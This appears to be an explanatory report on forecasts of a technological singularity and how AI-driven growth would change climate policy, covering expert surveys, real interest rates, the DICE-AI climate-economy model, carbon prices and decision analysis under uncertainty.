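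Faster AI progress may still not produce the kind of economic growth that Nordhaus describes. Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That would be more than double the recent rate, but even the top of the range is far below 20%. Only 35 people answered this question, while about 1,900 forecast the date of general AI, so the growth forecast is much less reliable.

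The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to forecast the effect of AI by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is a change comparable with the rise of humans. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave level 10 an 8.5% chance. Level 10 is the closest level to a singularity, so these answers suggest that informed people consider the chance of one by 2040 low but far from negligible. Both groups' average forecasts had risen among people who had also answered nine months earlier.

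Researchers disagree about the mechanism as well as the date. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found them divided over whether recursive improvement would lead to an explosion. In the study's definition, each AI system builds its successor faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". But ever-shorter cycles would normally produce faster-than-exponential growth, so two people could accept this definition and expect very different futures. In the Cybernews survey, 26% thought that AI that could improve itself with little human help already existed, though they probably did not mean a runaway process.

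### What well-known figures predict, and why

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and people then to merge with it, multiplying their intelligence enormously by 2045. His main reason is the long exponential fall in the price of computing. That trend is much better evidence that computing will be cheap than that the singularity will come in a particular year.

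In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could come as early as 2026. He predicted that it might then compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but he did not expect it to transform everything at once, because experiments take time and people have to agree to changes. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the four- to eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them, so that prediction looks too early, at least at OpenAI.

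The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to a September 2026 report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The author list shows that leading scientists take an intelligence explosion seriously enough to analyse it, but not that they agree on its probability or date. The authors who work for AI companies also have commercial interests in the subject.

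Yann LeCun, who shared that Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly by predicting text and so lack a model of the physical world to use for planning. He objects more to the present method than to early dates, since he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. If he is right, forecasts that extend the recent trend will fail, but a new method could still succeed by the mid-2030s.

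The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews. He argues that language models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and that more computing alone will not fix this. The recent gains on long software tasks are evidence against a strong version of his view, but agents' failures at choosing and judging research fit it fairly well.

### What interest rates imply

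Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong, whereas investors do. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, in an essay of 2023 and a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders in either case. In symbols, the Ramsey formula for the discount rate gains a term, δ, for the yearly chance of extinction:

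r = ρ + δ + ηg

The economists found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real interest rates. They concluded that rates in 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, whether beneficial or fatal, within about thirty years.

They preferred bonds to shares because a singularity has conflicting effects on share prices. Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the rate at which investors discount them, and the owners of today's companies might not receive those profits.

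The test detects near-certainty well but is poor at picking up a modest probability. Suppose ρ is 0.5%, η is 1.5, and growth is normally 2% a year but may jump to 20% after ten years and stay there. The real yield on a thirty-year bond then depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
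| 100% | 21.5% |

A 10% chance of a very good outcome before the bond matures adds only about a third of a percentage point to its yield, because investors price the bond almost entirely on the scenarios in which its payment is still worth something to them. A 10% chance of extinction over the same period adds the same amount, so a reader can't tell from the yield whether investors are allowing for a very good outcome or a very bad one.

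American thirty-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 2.5% for much of 2025. In the table, a one-point rise corresponds to the chance of a singularity going from zero to 25%. But government deficits and the end of central banks' bond-buying also push yields up, and nobody can cleanly separate these causes. Still, even 2.5% is low enough to make it very hard to believe that most investors expected explosive growth by the mid-2030s.

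*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looks for a more direct effect by measuring American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. Either would be a surprising reaction to an impressive new model. There were few releases, and other economic news in those weeks could also have affected yields, so the result is better evidence against a growing expectation of a singularity than for any particular explanation.

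Critics of the test can point out that investors who disagree with the market have little reason to bet against it. Someone who bets on higher rates because she expects a singularity would collect her winnings when everyone is already rich, and someone who expects extinction would not live to spend them. The bet pays off while the money is still useful only if other investors change their minds first, which could take many years. Workers who fear that AI will take away their wages may also save more, which pushes rates down even if they expect very fast growth in the overall economy.

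Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think an early singularity is likely, but weak evidence against a probability of 10% or even 20%, which is still high enough to matter for a decision about the next century.

### How good past forecasts have been

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that people did not tend to place it just before they expected to die. Many people suspect that predictions of a singularity follow this pattern, which the writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

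Armstrong and Sotala found that over a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. Experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and of people whose predictions had already failed. AI Impacts' 2024 date, 18 years ahead, falls in that range. But it is almost two decades earlier than AI Impacts' 2016 date, whereas a forecast that always stayed 20 years away would move later every year.

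Recent forecasts of how AI would perform on specific tests have often been too low. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

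This is a good reason to move the panel's dates for human-level AI somewhat earlier, though not in proportion. The panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including many in which nobody can quickly check the answers, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well AI would do in those.

People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that their scenario had been too fast on most of the things they could measure, with progress at only about 65% of its pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. Within nine months, by November, the same group calculated that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, was five months ahead of the scenario.

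## Climate-economy models: what faster growth from AI does to climate policy

If AI made the world much richer, the best carbon price might fall or rise, so a government can't set it from growth forecasts alone. It might fall because richer people can more easily bear a given loss, or rise because a larger economy emits more and has more to lose. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) quantified both effects by adding AI to DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. They found that AI lowers the best carbon price today, but fast growth from AI raises it by the end of the century.

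### How AI enters the model

The original DICE has one sector, which turns capital and labour into output. DICE-AI, a version by Ye and colleagues, adds a second sector that produces AI with its own workers and capital, such as data centres. AI affects the rest of the model in four ways.

| Effect of AI | How it works in the model | Assumed size |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI speeds up productivity growth and takes over tasks from workers | Capital's share of income rises from 30% towards 34% (slower future) or 40% (faster future) |
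| Energy use | A dollar of AI capital causes more emissions than a dollar of other capital | 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 |
| Savings | AI helps the rest of the economy emit less, at no extra cost | 3 billion tonnes in 2035, and never more than 10% of emissions |
| Adaptation | AI reduces the damage from a given amount of warming, for example through better flood warnings | About 21% of damage by 2050, and never more than 42% |

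Without AI, growth in output per person in the model declines to 1.8% a year. In the slower of two AI scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology, and growth is about 2.1% a year from mid-century. Growth rises to 4.1% a year by 2100 in the faster scenario, where AI resembles an industrial revolution.

Ye and colleagues based the slower future on economists' published estimates and deliberately chose cautious values. They based the faster one on an analogy with three past industrial revolutions, each of which they calculated had multiplied growth by between 2.1 and 2.5, and assumed the AI sector would do roughly the same. The analogy is loose, because their third revolution is the digital one after 1970, and world output per person grew more slowly in the decades after that date than in the 1950s and 1960s.

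The size of the adaptation effect is largely a guess. Ye and colleagues assumed that unlimited AI would halve the damage to farming, health, coasts and several other sectors and do nothing for the rest, such as wetlands and tourism. They acknowledge that nobody yet has empirical evidence of how much AI can reduce the harm from warming.

### Emissions and warming under weak policy

The weak policy in the model is a world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year.

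| | Without AI | Slower future | Faster future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra from computing | none | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra from a larger economy | none | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| AI's savings | none | about 8 | about 12 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Highest warming after 2100 | 5.4°C | 6.4°C | 6.9°C |

The slower scenario raises the temperature by only 0.1°C by 2100 but raises the eventual peak by 1°C, because much of the extra carbon dioxide enters the air late in the century or after it.

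In the faster future, computing alone emits about 40 billion tonnes a year by 2100, slightly more than the whole world now emits from fossil fuels. This figure depends on the assumption that, after 2050, AI equipment becomes cleaner no faster than the rest of the economy. Data centres could switch to clean electricity well before 2100, but that would remove only part of these emissions, since Ye and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the energy goes into making the equipment and buildings. Without emissions from computing, the faster future would produce about 75 billion tonnes a year, close to the total in the slower one.

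### AI's own emissions and savings

Several earlier studies concluded that AI would reduce emissions, but they addressed a narrower question. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) studied power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together cause nearly half of global emissions. It estimated how much AI could speed up adoption of low-carbon products by making them cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain. For example, AI might find proteins that taste more like meat, or cheaper materials for car batteries. It also estimated how much more efficiently people would use these products, for instance by sharing electric cars.

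AI could cut global emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to the London School of Economics statement *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. Stern and colleagues, who did the study, expect this to be more than all uses of AI will add through data centres. However, they left out economic growth, the use of AI in high-emission activities, and rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more convenient. Their result therefore estimates how much AI could help climate action, not its total effect on emissions.

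The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates smaller savings. Its analysts wrote in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which could rise to 500 million in 2035 if people adopt AI rapidly. In the IEA's main scenario, these emissions could double by 2035 but would still be less than 1.5% of the energy sector's total.

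Wide use of existing AI applications could also cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). OGN News' *Digital Transformation* reports that the IEA puts the reduction in end uses such as transport and buildings at 1.4 billion tonnes, about three times the emissions of data centres in the high-demand scenario.

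These savings are much less certain than the emissions from data centres, which companies are already building. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, nothing currently ensures that people will widely adopt the energy-saving applications, and their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if passengers left trains and buses for self-driving cars. A later IEA study, covered in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, found that energy companies were adopting AI tools too slowly to keep up with the growth in data centres' energy demand.

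Ye and colleagues put the savings in 2035 at 3 billion tonnes, roughly midway between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and colleagues, but reach the opposite conclusion because they include economic growth and continue to 2100. To cancel the extra emissions in their model, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the slower future and 90% in the faster one. They consider both cuts unlikely, but note that Sweden, which taxes carbon heavily, once achieved a cut comparable to the smaller one in four years. The claim that AI raises emissions is therefore much stronger for the faster future than for the slower one.

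### What the extra warming costs

Ye and colleagues compare the gains from AI with the harm from its emissions by converting both into a permanent percentage change in everyone's consumption. A loss of 5%, for example, means the warming is as bad as cutting consumption by 5% every year. The percentages below are relative to consumption in a world without AI but with the best climate policy.

| | Slower future | Faster future |
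|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI before its extra warming | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Loss from its extra warming under weak policy | 1.6% | 23.2% |
| Loss with the best carbon price | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Loss with a 2°C limit on warming | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Under weak climate policy, warming cancels about a fifth of AI's gains in the slower future and about a quarter in the faster one. People in the faster future are still far better off than they would be without AI, so these figures are a poor argument for stopping AI to protect the climate. They do support pricing carbon, which removes almost all of the loss.

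Carbon pricing also makes investment in AI more worthwhile, because unchecked warming would reduce the output that AI helps to produce. In the faster future, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1% under weak policy and 12.7% under a 2°C limit. The paper's figures imply that the emissions cuts needed to stay within that limit would cost just under 3% of world output in 2100 in either future. The share is similar because both the dollar cost and the economy are nearly four times as large in the faster future.

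### A lower carbon price now and a higher one later

The best carbon price equals the harm done by one more tonne of emissions if governments everywhere charge that price, now and in the future. The table gives this price in 2019 dollars.

| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 | Highest warming this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $69 | $132 | $356 | 2.6°C |
| Slower future | $53 | $105 | $291 | 2.8°C |
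| Faster future | $36 | $105 | $557 | 3.3°C |

The carbon price is lower throughout in the slower AI future, mainly because of the assumption that AI helps adaptation. Under weak policy, the harm from a tonne emitted in 2025 is $84 without AI, $83 with slower AI that does not help adaptation, and $61 with slower AI that does. There is little evidence for this assumption, so a government should be wary of relying on it to cut its carbon price.

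With faster growth from AI, the carbon price starts at about half its level without AI but rises above it in the 2060s. Emissions cuts follow a similar path. The world cuts 37% of its emissions in 2050, compared with 40% without AI, and all of them by 2100, compared with 77%.

But the low starting price of $36 depends on later governments pricing carbon correctly. If they do not, or if they commit to a temperature limit, fast growth raises today's price.

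| Harm or price per tonne in 2025 | Without AI | Slower future | Faster future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy everywhere | $69 | $53 | $36 |
| Weak policy continues | $84 | $61 | $105 |
| 2°C limit | $105 | $98 | $171 |

Under weak policy, fast growth adds so much warming that each further tonne does more harm, reaching $4,239 a tonne by 2100. (The paper's text gives $4,107, but its table lists that as the figure without adaptation.) Under a 2°C limit, the carbon price depends on how hard the limit is to meet, and a larger economy has more emissions to cut. A government that expects fast growth but doubts that others will price carbon therefore has a reason to value today's cuts more highly.

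### Why growth can lower today's price

A short calculation gives most of the explanation. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today destroys a fixed fraction m of world output in every later year, and that population is constant. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at rate g, the loss in year t is

m · Y₀ · e^(gt)

Ramsey's formula sets the discount rate at ρ + ηg, where ρ is impatience and η is the weight on inequality between generations. Multiplying the loss by the discount factor gives its present value:

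m · Y₀ · e^(−[ρ + (η − 1)g]t)

Adding up all future years gives the harm from the tonne:

m · Y₀ / (ρ + (η − 1)g)

In *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2025), the carbon price is also proportional to output and falls as the discount rate rises.

If η is 1, growth does not affect the result. A person who is twice as rich loses twice as many dollars to the same percentage damage, but each dollar is worth half as much to them, so the effects cancel. Growth lowers today's price if η is above 1, because a dollar then loses value faster than income rises, and raises it if η is below 1.

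Ye and colleagues use a ρ of 1.1% and an η of 1.35, the average recommendations in a survey of economists. The table applies the formula with that ρ and scales each column so that the price at 1.8% growth is 100.

| Growth per person | η = 1 | η = 1.35 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4.1% a year | 100 | 68 | 56 |
| 20% a year | 100 | 21 | 14 |

With an η of 1.35, growth of 4.1% would cut today's price by about a third, and growth at Nordhaus's threshold of 20% would cut it by about four-fifths. These cuts are large, but far smaller than discounting alone suggests. At 20% growth, with ρ at 0.5% and η at 1.5, a dollar of damage twenty years away is worth half a cent today, but this leaves out any growth in the damage. Output would grow 38-fold in that time, and if the damage grew as much, it would be worth about 19 cents today. The same calculation at 2% growth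 gives 75 cents.

The price later rises roughly as fast as the economy because, in the formula, the harm is proportional to output at the time of emission. In DICE-AI, the price rises by about 3.7% a year between 2025 and 2100 in the faster-growth scenario, compared with 2.2% without AI.

The cancellation holds only if warming stays fixed and damage grows in line with output. Damage in DICE rises with the square of the warming, so a tonne does twice as much harm at 4°C as at 2°C. This is why fast growth raises today's price under weak policy. A richer society might protect itself well enough that damage grew more slowly than output, which would lower the price. But people might also care more about extinct species and lost coastlines as they became richer, which would raise it.

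### The damage function matters more than the AI scenario

Ye and colleagues recalculated the best carbon price under other assumptions about damage and discounting. The results for 2025 are as follows.

| Assumption | Slower future | Faster future |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version (3.1% of output lost at 3°C) | $53 | $36 |
| Milder damage (2.1% of output lost at 3°C) | $29 | $19 |
| Damage to growth (0.6 points a year at 3°C) | $599 | $313 |
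| Lower discounting, from Stern's earlier review for the British government | $118 | $76 |
| Higher discounting, from Nordhaus's earlier work | $40 | $29 |

In the faster future, the price ranges from $19 to $313 depending on the damage function, a factor of about 16. Changing the discounting moves it by a factor of less than three. For any given damage function, the price is between a third and a half lower in the faster future than in the slower one.

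The $313 figure comes from assuming that warming reduces the economy's growth rate. In the standard version, 3°C of warming lowers output by about 3%, and that percentage does not rise unless warming increases. If the same warming instead took 0.6 percentage points off growth every year, output after fifty years would be about 26% lower than it would be without warming.

When warming damages growth, weak climate policy also turns AI from a net gain into a slight net loss in the slower future, because the harm from its extra emissions comes to 106% of its gains. In the faster future, AI still leaves people much better off, although warming cancels 45% of the gains.

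Ye and colleagues did not estimate how likely each of their three damage functions is, so the range from $19 to $313 is not a probability range. Economists also disagree about whether warming has a lasting effect on growth, but they can study that question with data on existing economies, whereas nobody can observe growth in 2080. Better evidence on damage would probably do more to settle today's carbon price than better forecasts of AI, at least for growth within the range that Ye and colleagues considered.

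### How far the model is from a singularity

Growth of 4.1% a year doubles the economy about every 17 years and is only about a fifth of Nordhaus's threshold. The equations of DICE-AI also prevent runaway growth, because they set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1, cap capital's share of income at 40%, and assume that each advance in productivity makes the next one harder. The results therefore apply to a world in which AI is a very successful technology. Extending them to a singularity requires simpler arithmetic like that in the growth table.

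The planner in the model also knows from the start which future will arrive, which real governments do not. The paper's rounded figures imply that in the faster future the world invests something like $20 trillion in AI in 2025, more than a tenth of output. Investing so much leaves people less to consume, so paying for abatement hurts them more, which probably accounts for part of the low price of $36. Real investors have not behaved this way. Ye and colleagues put actual investment in 2020 at $0.42 trillion.

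AI never causes a catastrophe in the model either. In the formula above, adding a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction to ρ would lower today's price by about a fifth at 1.8% growth. A disaster that people survived could raise the price, because the same damage would hurt a poorer population more.

Ye and colleagues fixed climate sensitivity at 3°C, so their results leave out the possibility that the climate responds more strongly than expected. In their 2,000 simulations, they randomly varied only AI's effects on adaptation, its carbon intensity and its savings. Their ranges for emissions and warming are therefore too narrow as a guide to what could happen.

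DICE-AI leaves out any effect of AI on the cost of abatement, which is perhaps its most surprising omission. The cost of clean technology follows the same path as in DICE, however much AI speeds up research elsewhere. An AI boom large enough to double economic growth would very likely improve batteries, reactors or carbon removal too.

### What happens if clean technology gets cheaper

Coppens and colleagues examine how the falling cost of cutting emissions should affect climate policy, though they do not model AI. They mainly distinguish costs that fall regardless of climate policy from costs that fall because people use the technology. For example, better phone batteries make electric cars cheaper even without climate policy, while solar panel manufacturers cut their costs largely by making more panels.

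Coppens and colleagues used 739 scenarios from 13 families of climate-economy models to estimate how quickly costs fall in those models. They then calculated the best policy in a simple model of their own.

| | Spending on the last tonne cut, 2020 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs do not fall | $191 | 3.0°C |
| Costs fall with time | $140 | 2.5°C |
| Costs fall with use | $213 | 2.4°C |

If the cost of cutting emissions falls by itself, the best policy is to cut less now and more later. Emissions are then higher until 2036 than they would be without technical progress, and fall well below that path afterwards. If the cost falls as clean technology is used, early cuts also make later cuts cheaper. The best policy in 2020 is then a carbon price of $143 a tonne and a subsidy of $70 for using clean technology.

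AI could contribute to both kinds of progress. If an AI system designed a better solar cell, costs would fall without any climate policy, which favours some delay. But manufacturers and installers would still have to learn to make and fit the cells cheaply, which favours an early start. The savings from experience differ greatly between technologies. Coppens and colleagues cite estimates that each doubling of cumulative use has cut the cost of batteries by 42% and solar power by 32%, but has not cut the cost of nuclear power.

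Within the range tested, the speed of technological progress makes little difference to today's abatement effort. If abatement costs fall over time, spending on the last tonne of emissions cut in 2020 is $144 with slow progress and $137 with fast progress; if costs fall as the technology is used, the figures are $210 and $215. Even in the fast case, abatement costs fall by only a third between 2020 and 2040, a modest drop compared with what an intelligence explosion might bring. Still, the small differences suggest that a government doesn't need to forecast technology precisely to set a sensible policy now.

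A strict temperature limit weakens the case for extra early spending. With warming capped at 1.75°C, technological progress reduces the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions in 2020 by 26% if costs fall with time and by 33% if they fall with use. Emissions have to fall so quickly under the cap that cheaper technology mainly saves money.

The effect of AI also depends on whether it makes clean technology cheaper or the whole economy more efficient. The savings in DICE-AI make the whole economy more efficient. Coppens and colleagues find that greater efficiency probably lowers emissions at first but leads to a higher temperature in the long run. Once an economy emits little carbon per dollar of output, the remaining emissions are the hardest to remove, so the best policy leaves more of them. Cheaper clean technology lowers the long-run temperature.

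These estimates are sensitive to the method. In the previous year's version of the paper, Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2024) used 109 scenarios and found that technical progress lowered warming in 2100 by only 0.2–0.3°C, about half the reduction in the newer version.

The models that governments use mostly leave out the benefits of starting early. Coppens and colleagues reviewed 22 families of models and found that in 13, including DICE, the cost of clean technology falls independently of climate policy. In five others, using clean technology makes it cheaper, but the choice of when to use it leaves out this benefit. Only four include the full effect. Coppens and colleagues also know of no model in which a government gradually learns how fast clean technology is improving and adjusts its emissions accordingly, although real governments have to choose between acting and waiting under those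 conditions.

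## Decision analysis: acting now when both the climate and the technology are uncertain

A government has to decide this year how much to spend on cutting emissions, although it doesn't know how much harm warming will do or whether AI will transform the economy first. It can often decide without settling either question, because a wide range of forecasts supports the same choice.

### Whether AI should change climate plans

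Some people who expect advanced AI soon think century-long climate plans have become less important. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* argues that technological risks may arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. It describes three scenarios for AI and discusses how climate researchers should divide their effort between near-term and long-term questions, but does not recommend a single response.

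Others go further in online discussions. They point out that many forecasts put human-level AI in the 2030s, whereas the West Antarctic ice sheet would take centuries to melt and the Amazon would take decades to turn from forest to grassland. They would therefore shift effort from cutting emissions to adaptation, and to disasters that could happen within twenty years, such as extreme weather on several continents at once.

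This argument is flawed because climate damage can become unavoidable long before it occurs. An ice sheet that takes centuries to melt may pass the point of no return within decades because of carbon dioxide people are emitting now. Adaptation is also an imperfect substitute for cutting emissions. *Power Couple?* (2026) notes that cheaper adaptation lowers the benefit of emissions cuts, but that unchecked warming can outstrip people's capacity to adapt. The argument is stronger for a donor with a small budget than for a government, which can pay for both. Even a donor convinced that AI will arrive soon may have more reason to fund work on AI risk than to rearrange climate projects.

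The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder thinks AI would come too late to help with climate change. In *No time for the singularity*, he argues that even if computers far surpass people in about 25 years, people have to solve the climate problem within ten, using existing technology such as wind power, because no amount of intelligence can undo irreversible damage.

Some losses, such as extinct species, can't be reversed. But people can take carbon dioxide out of the air if they have enough energy. Twenty-five years of emissions at about today's rate come to roughly a trillion tonnes. Separating that much from the air would take at least four years of the world's present electricity output, and existing machines need more than ten times that minimum. A singularity could therefore undo part of the warming if it produced vast amounts of clean energy, but not if it produced only better software.

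### A worked decision

Suppose abatement costs 2% of output and avoids damage worth 6%, both in present value. Let p be the chance that a singularity comes before the damage does. Let q be the chance that it then makes abatement redundant, either by making carbon removal cheap or by ending the society that would have benefited. Abatement keeps its value with probability 1 − pq, so it pays when

(1 − pq) × 6 > 2

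which means that pq has to be below two-thirds.

| p | q | pq | Expected benefit (% of output) | Net gain (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 11% chance that AI would change the world by 2040 as much as the rise of humans did. With p at 11%, abatement is worthwhile even if q is 100%. With p at 80%, q would have to exceed 83% to reverse the decision, which means the great majority of singularities would have to either make carbon removal very cheap or end society. An economic singularity of the kind Nordhaus describes might do neither.

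The two-thirds threshold depends on abatement being worth three times its cost. If abatement avoided damage worth only 2.5%, the threshold would fall to 20%. Governments can choose among many emissions cuts, and the most expensive ones have benefits that barely exceed their costs, even without AI. With a pq of 10%, the highest price worth paying to avoid a tonne of emissions would be about 10% lower. It is therefore reasonable to drop some of the most expensive cuts because of the prospect of a singularity, but not to abandon abatement altogether.

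The calculation also treats all the avoided damage as coming after the singularity, which exaggerates the loss. If a third of it came earlier, that part alone would be worth 2% of output, and abatement would break even even if pq were 100%.

A singularity could also make abatement more valuable. In DICE-AI, fast growth raises the harm from a tonne emitted in 2025 if climate policy stays weak. Suppose a singularity has a 50% chance (q) of making abatement redundant, and otherwise makes it worth twice as much as it would be without a singularity. The two effects then cancel, so the probability of a singularity (p) does not affect the decision.

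A singularity could also reduce the value of abatement without making it redundant. If it made people ten times richer, a given percentage loss would matter about a third as much as before, using an η of 1.5 in Ramsey's formula. This has the same effect as a q of 68%. Even with p at 50%, pq would be only 34%, so the benefits of abatement would still comfortably exceed its cost.

The comparison so far has been between abatement and spending nothing. Someone who sets q high because they expect AI to kill everyone should also compare abatement with spending the same money on preventing that, since abatement could be better than spending nothing but still worse than prevention.

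### Raising the discount rate because of AI

Instead of estimating pq for each policy, a government could raise its discount rate to allow for a singularity. This seems reasonable because benefits in 2120 are more likely to be redundant than benefits in 2040. If the chance of a singularity is 2% a year and q is 50%, the obvious adjustment is to add one percentage point to the rate.

But adding a constant to the discount rate treats the risk as if it recurred forever. A singularity happens only once, and a policy that is still useful afterward no longer faces that risk. The table compares the share of a benefit's value that remains under each method, before ordinary discounting.

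| Years until the benefit | Adding one point to the discount rate | Allowing for one singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 200 | 14% | 51% |

The methods give nearly the same value for benefits within twenty years. For benefits two centuries away, the higher discount rate leaves 14% of the value, but the correct figure never falls below 50%, because half of all singularities would leave the policy useful.

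A higher discount rate also marks down every policy by the same amount, although a singularity would affect flood defences, pensions and nuclear waste stores differently. Estimating q separately for each policy takes more work but avoids this mistake. Extinction is the exception, since it would end the benefits of every policy.

### What changes if the government learns first

The 6% benefit is an average. Suppose the avoided damage is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. A government that has to decide immediately makes the same choice as before. If it could learn the true figure first, it would skip abatement if the damage was 2%, because any chance of redundancy would push the expected benefit below the cost. If the damage was 10%, it would abate as long as pq was below 80%. The table gives the expected net gain as a percentage of output.

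| pq | Decide without learning | Learn the damage first | Learn first whether AI makes abatement redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0 (no abatement) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With pq at 25%, knowing the size of the avoided damage is worth 0.25% of output, and knowing about AI is worth 0.5%. This ranking depends on how uncertain the damage is. If the avoided damage were either zero or 12%, knowing which would be worth 1% of output, twice as much as knowing about AI.

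These gains assume that learning takes no time, but carbon accumulates while the government waits. With pq at 25%, waiting to learn how large the damage will be is worthwhile only if the delay makes less than about 7% of the avoidable damage unavoidable. The limit is about 11% for waiting to learn about AI.

Ten years of emissions at today's rate add roughly 0.2°C of warming. Delaying a plan that would avoid 2°C of warming for ten years would therefore lose at most about a tenth of the plan's benefit. That loss could cancel most or all of the gain from learning, even if the question were fully settled by the end of the decade.

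### Sunk spending and accumulated carbon

*What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck 2020) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours acting early in case the damage turns out to be severe. But money spent on abatement mostly can't be recovered if the damage turns out to be mild, which favours waiting.

He illustrates the conflict with two decisions forty years apart. At each date, society can spend nothing on abatement and emit 10 units of carbon dioxide, or spend 6% of output and emit 2. At first, society doesn't know whether carbon in the air will prove harmless or harmful, and considers the two equally likely. By the second date it knows, and spends on abatement only if the carbon is harmful.

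If half the carbon emitted early leaves the air within the forty years, early abatement reduces the expected loss from 11.5% of output to 7%. Abatement costs 6%, more than the 4.5% it saves, so waiting is better. If none of the carbon leaves, early abatement saves 7.5%, so acting at once is better. In that case, the two choices would be about equal if abatement cost 8%.

Pindyck puts the real-world rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air at 0.25% to 0.5% a year, so only 10% to 18% would leave in forty years. At those rates, early abatement in his example would save about 7% of output. But he invented the example's costs and damages to show how the choice works, and he does not think anyone knows enough to say which irreversibility matters more in reality.

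The example illustrates how long carbon lasts better than it illustrates the value of learning. If society had learned nothing more by the second date, early abatement would save about 4.5% in the first case and 7.4% in the second, so neither choice would change.

Cheap carbon removal would weaken the argument for early action because carbon would leave the air faster. At Pindyck's real-world rates, a 12% to 18% chance of free and complete removal after forty years would be enough to favor waiting. This is far below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example because abatement here saves only slightly more than it costs.

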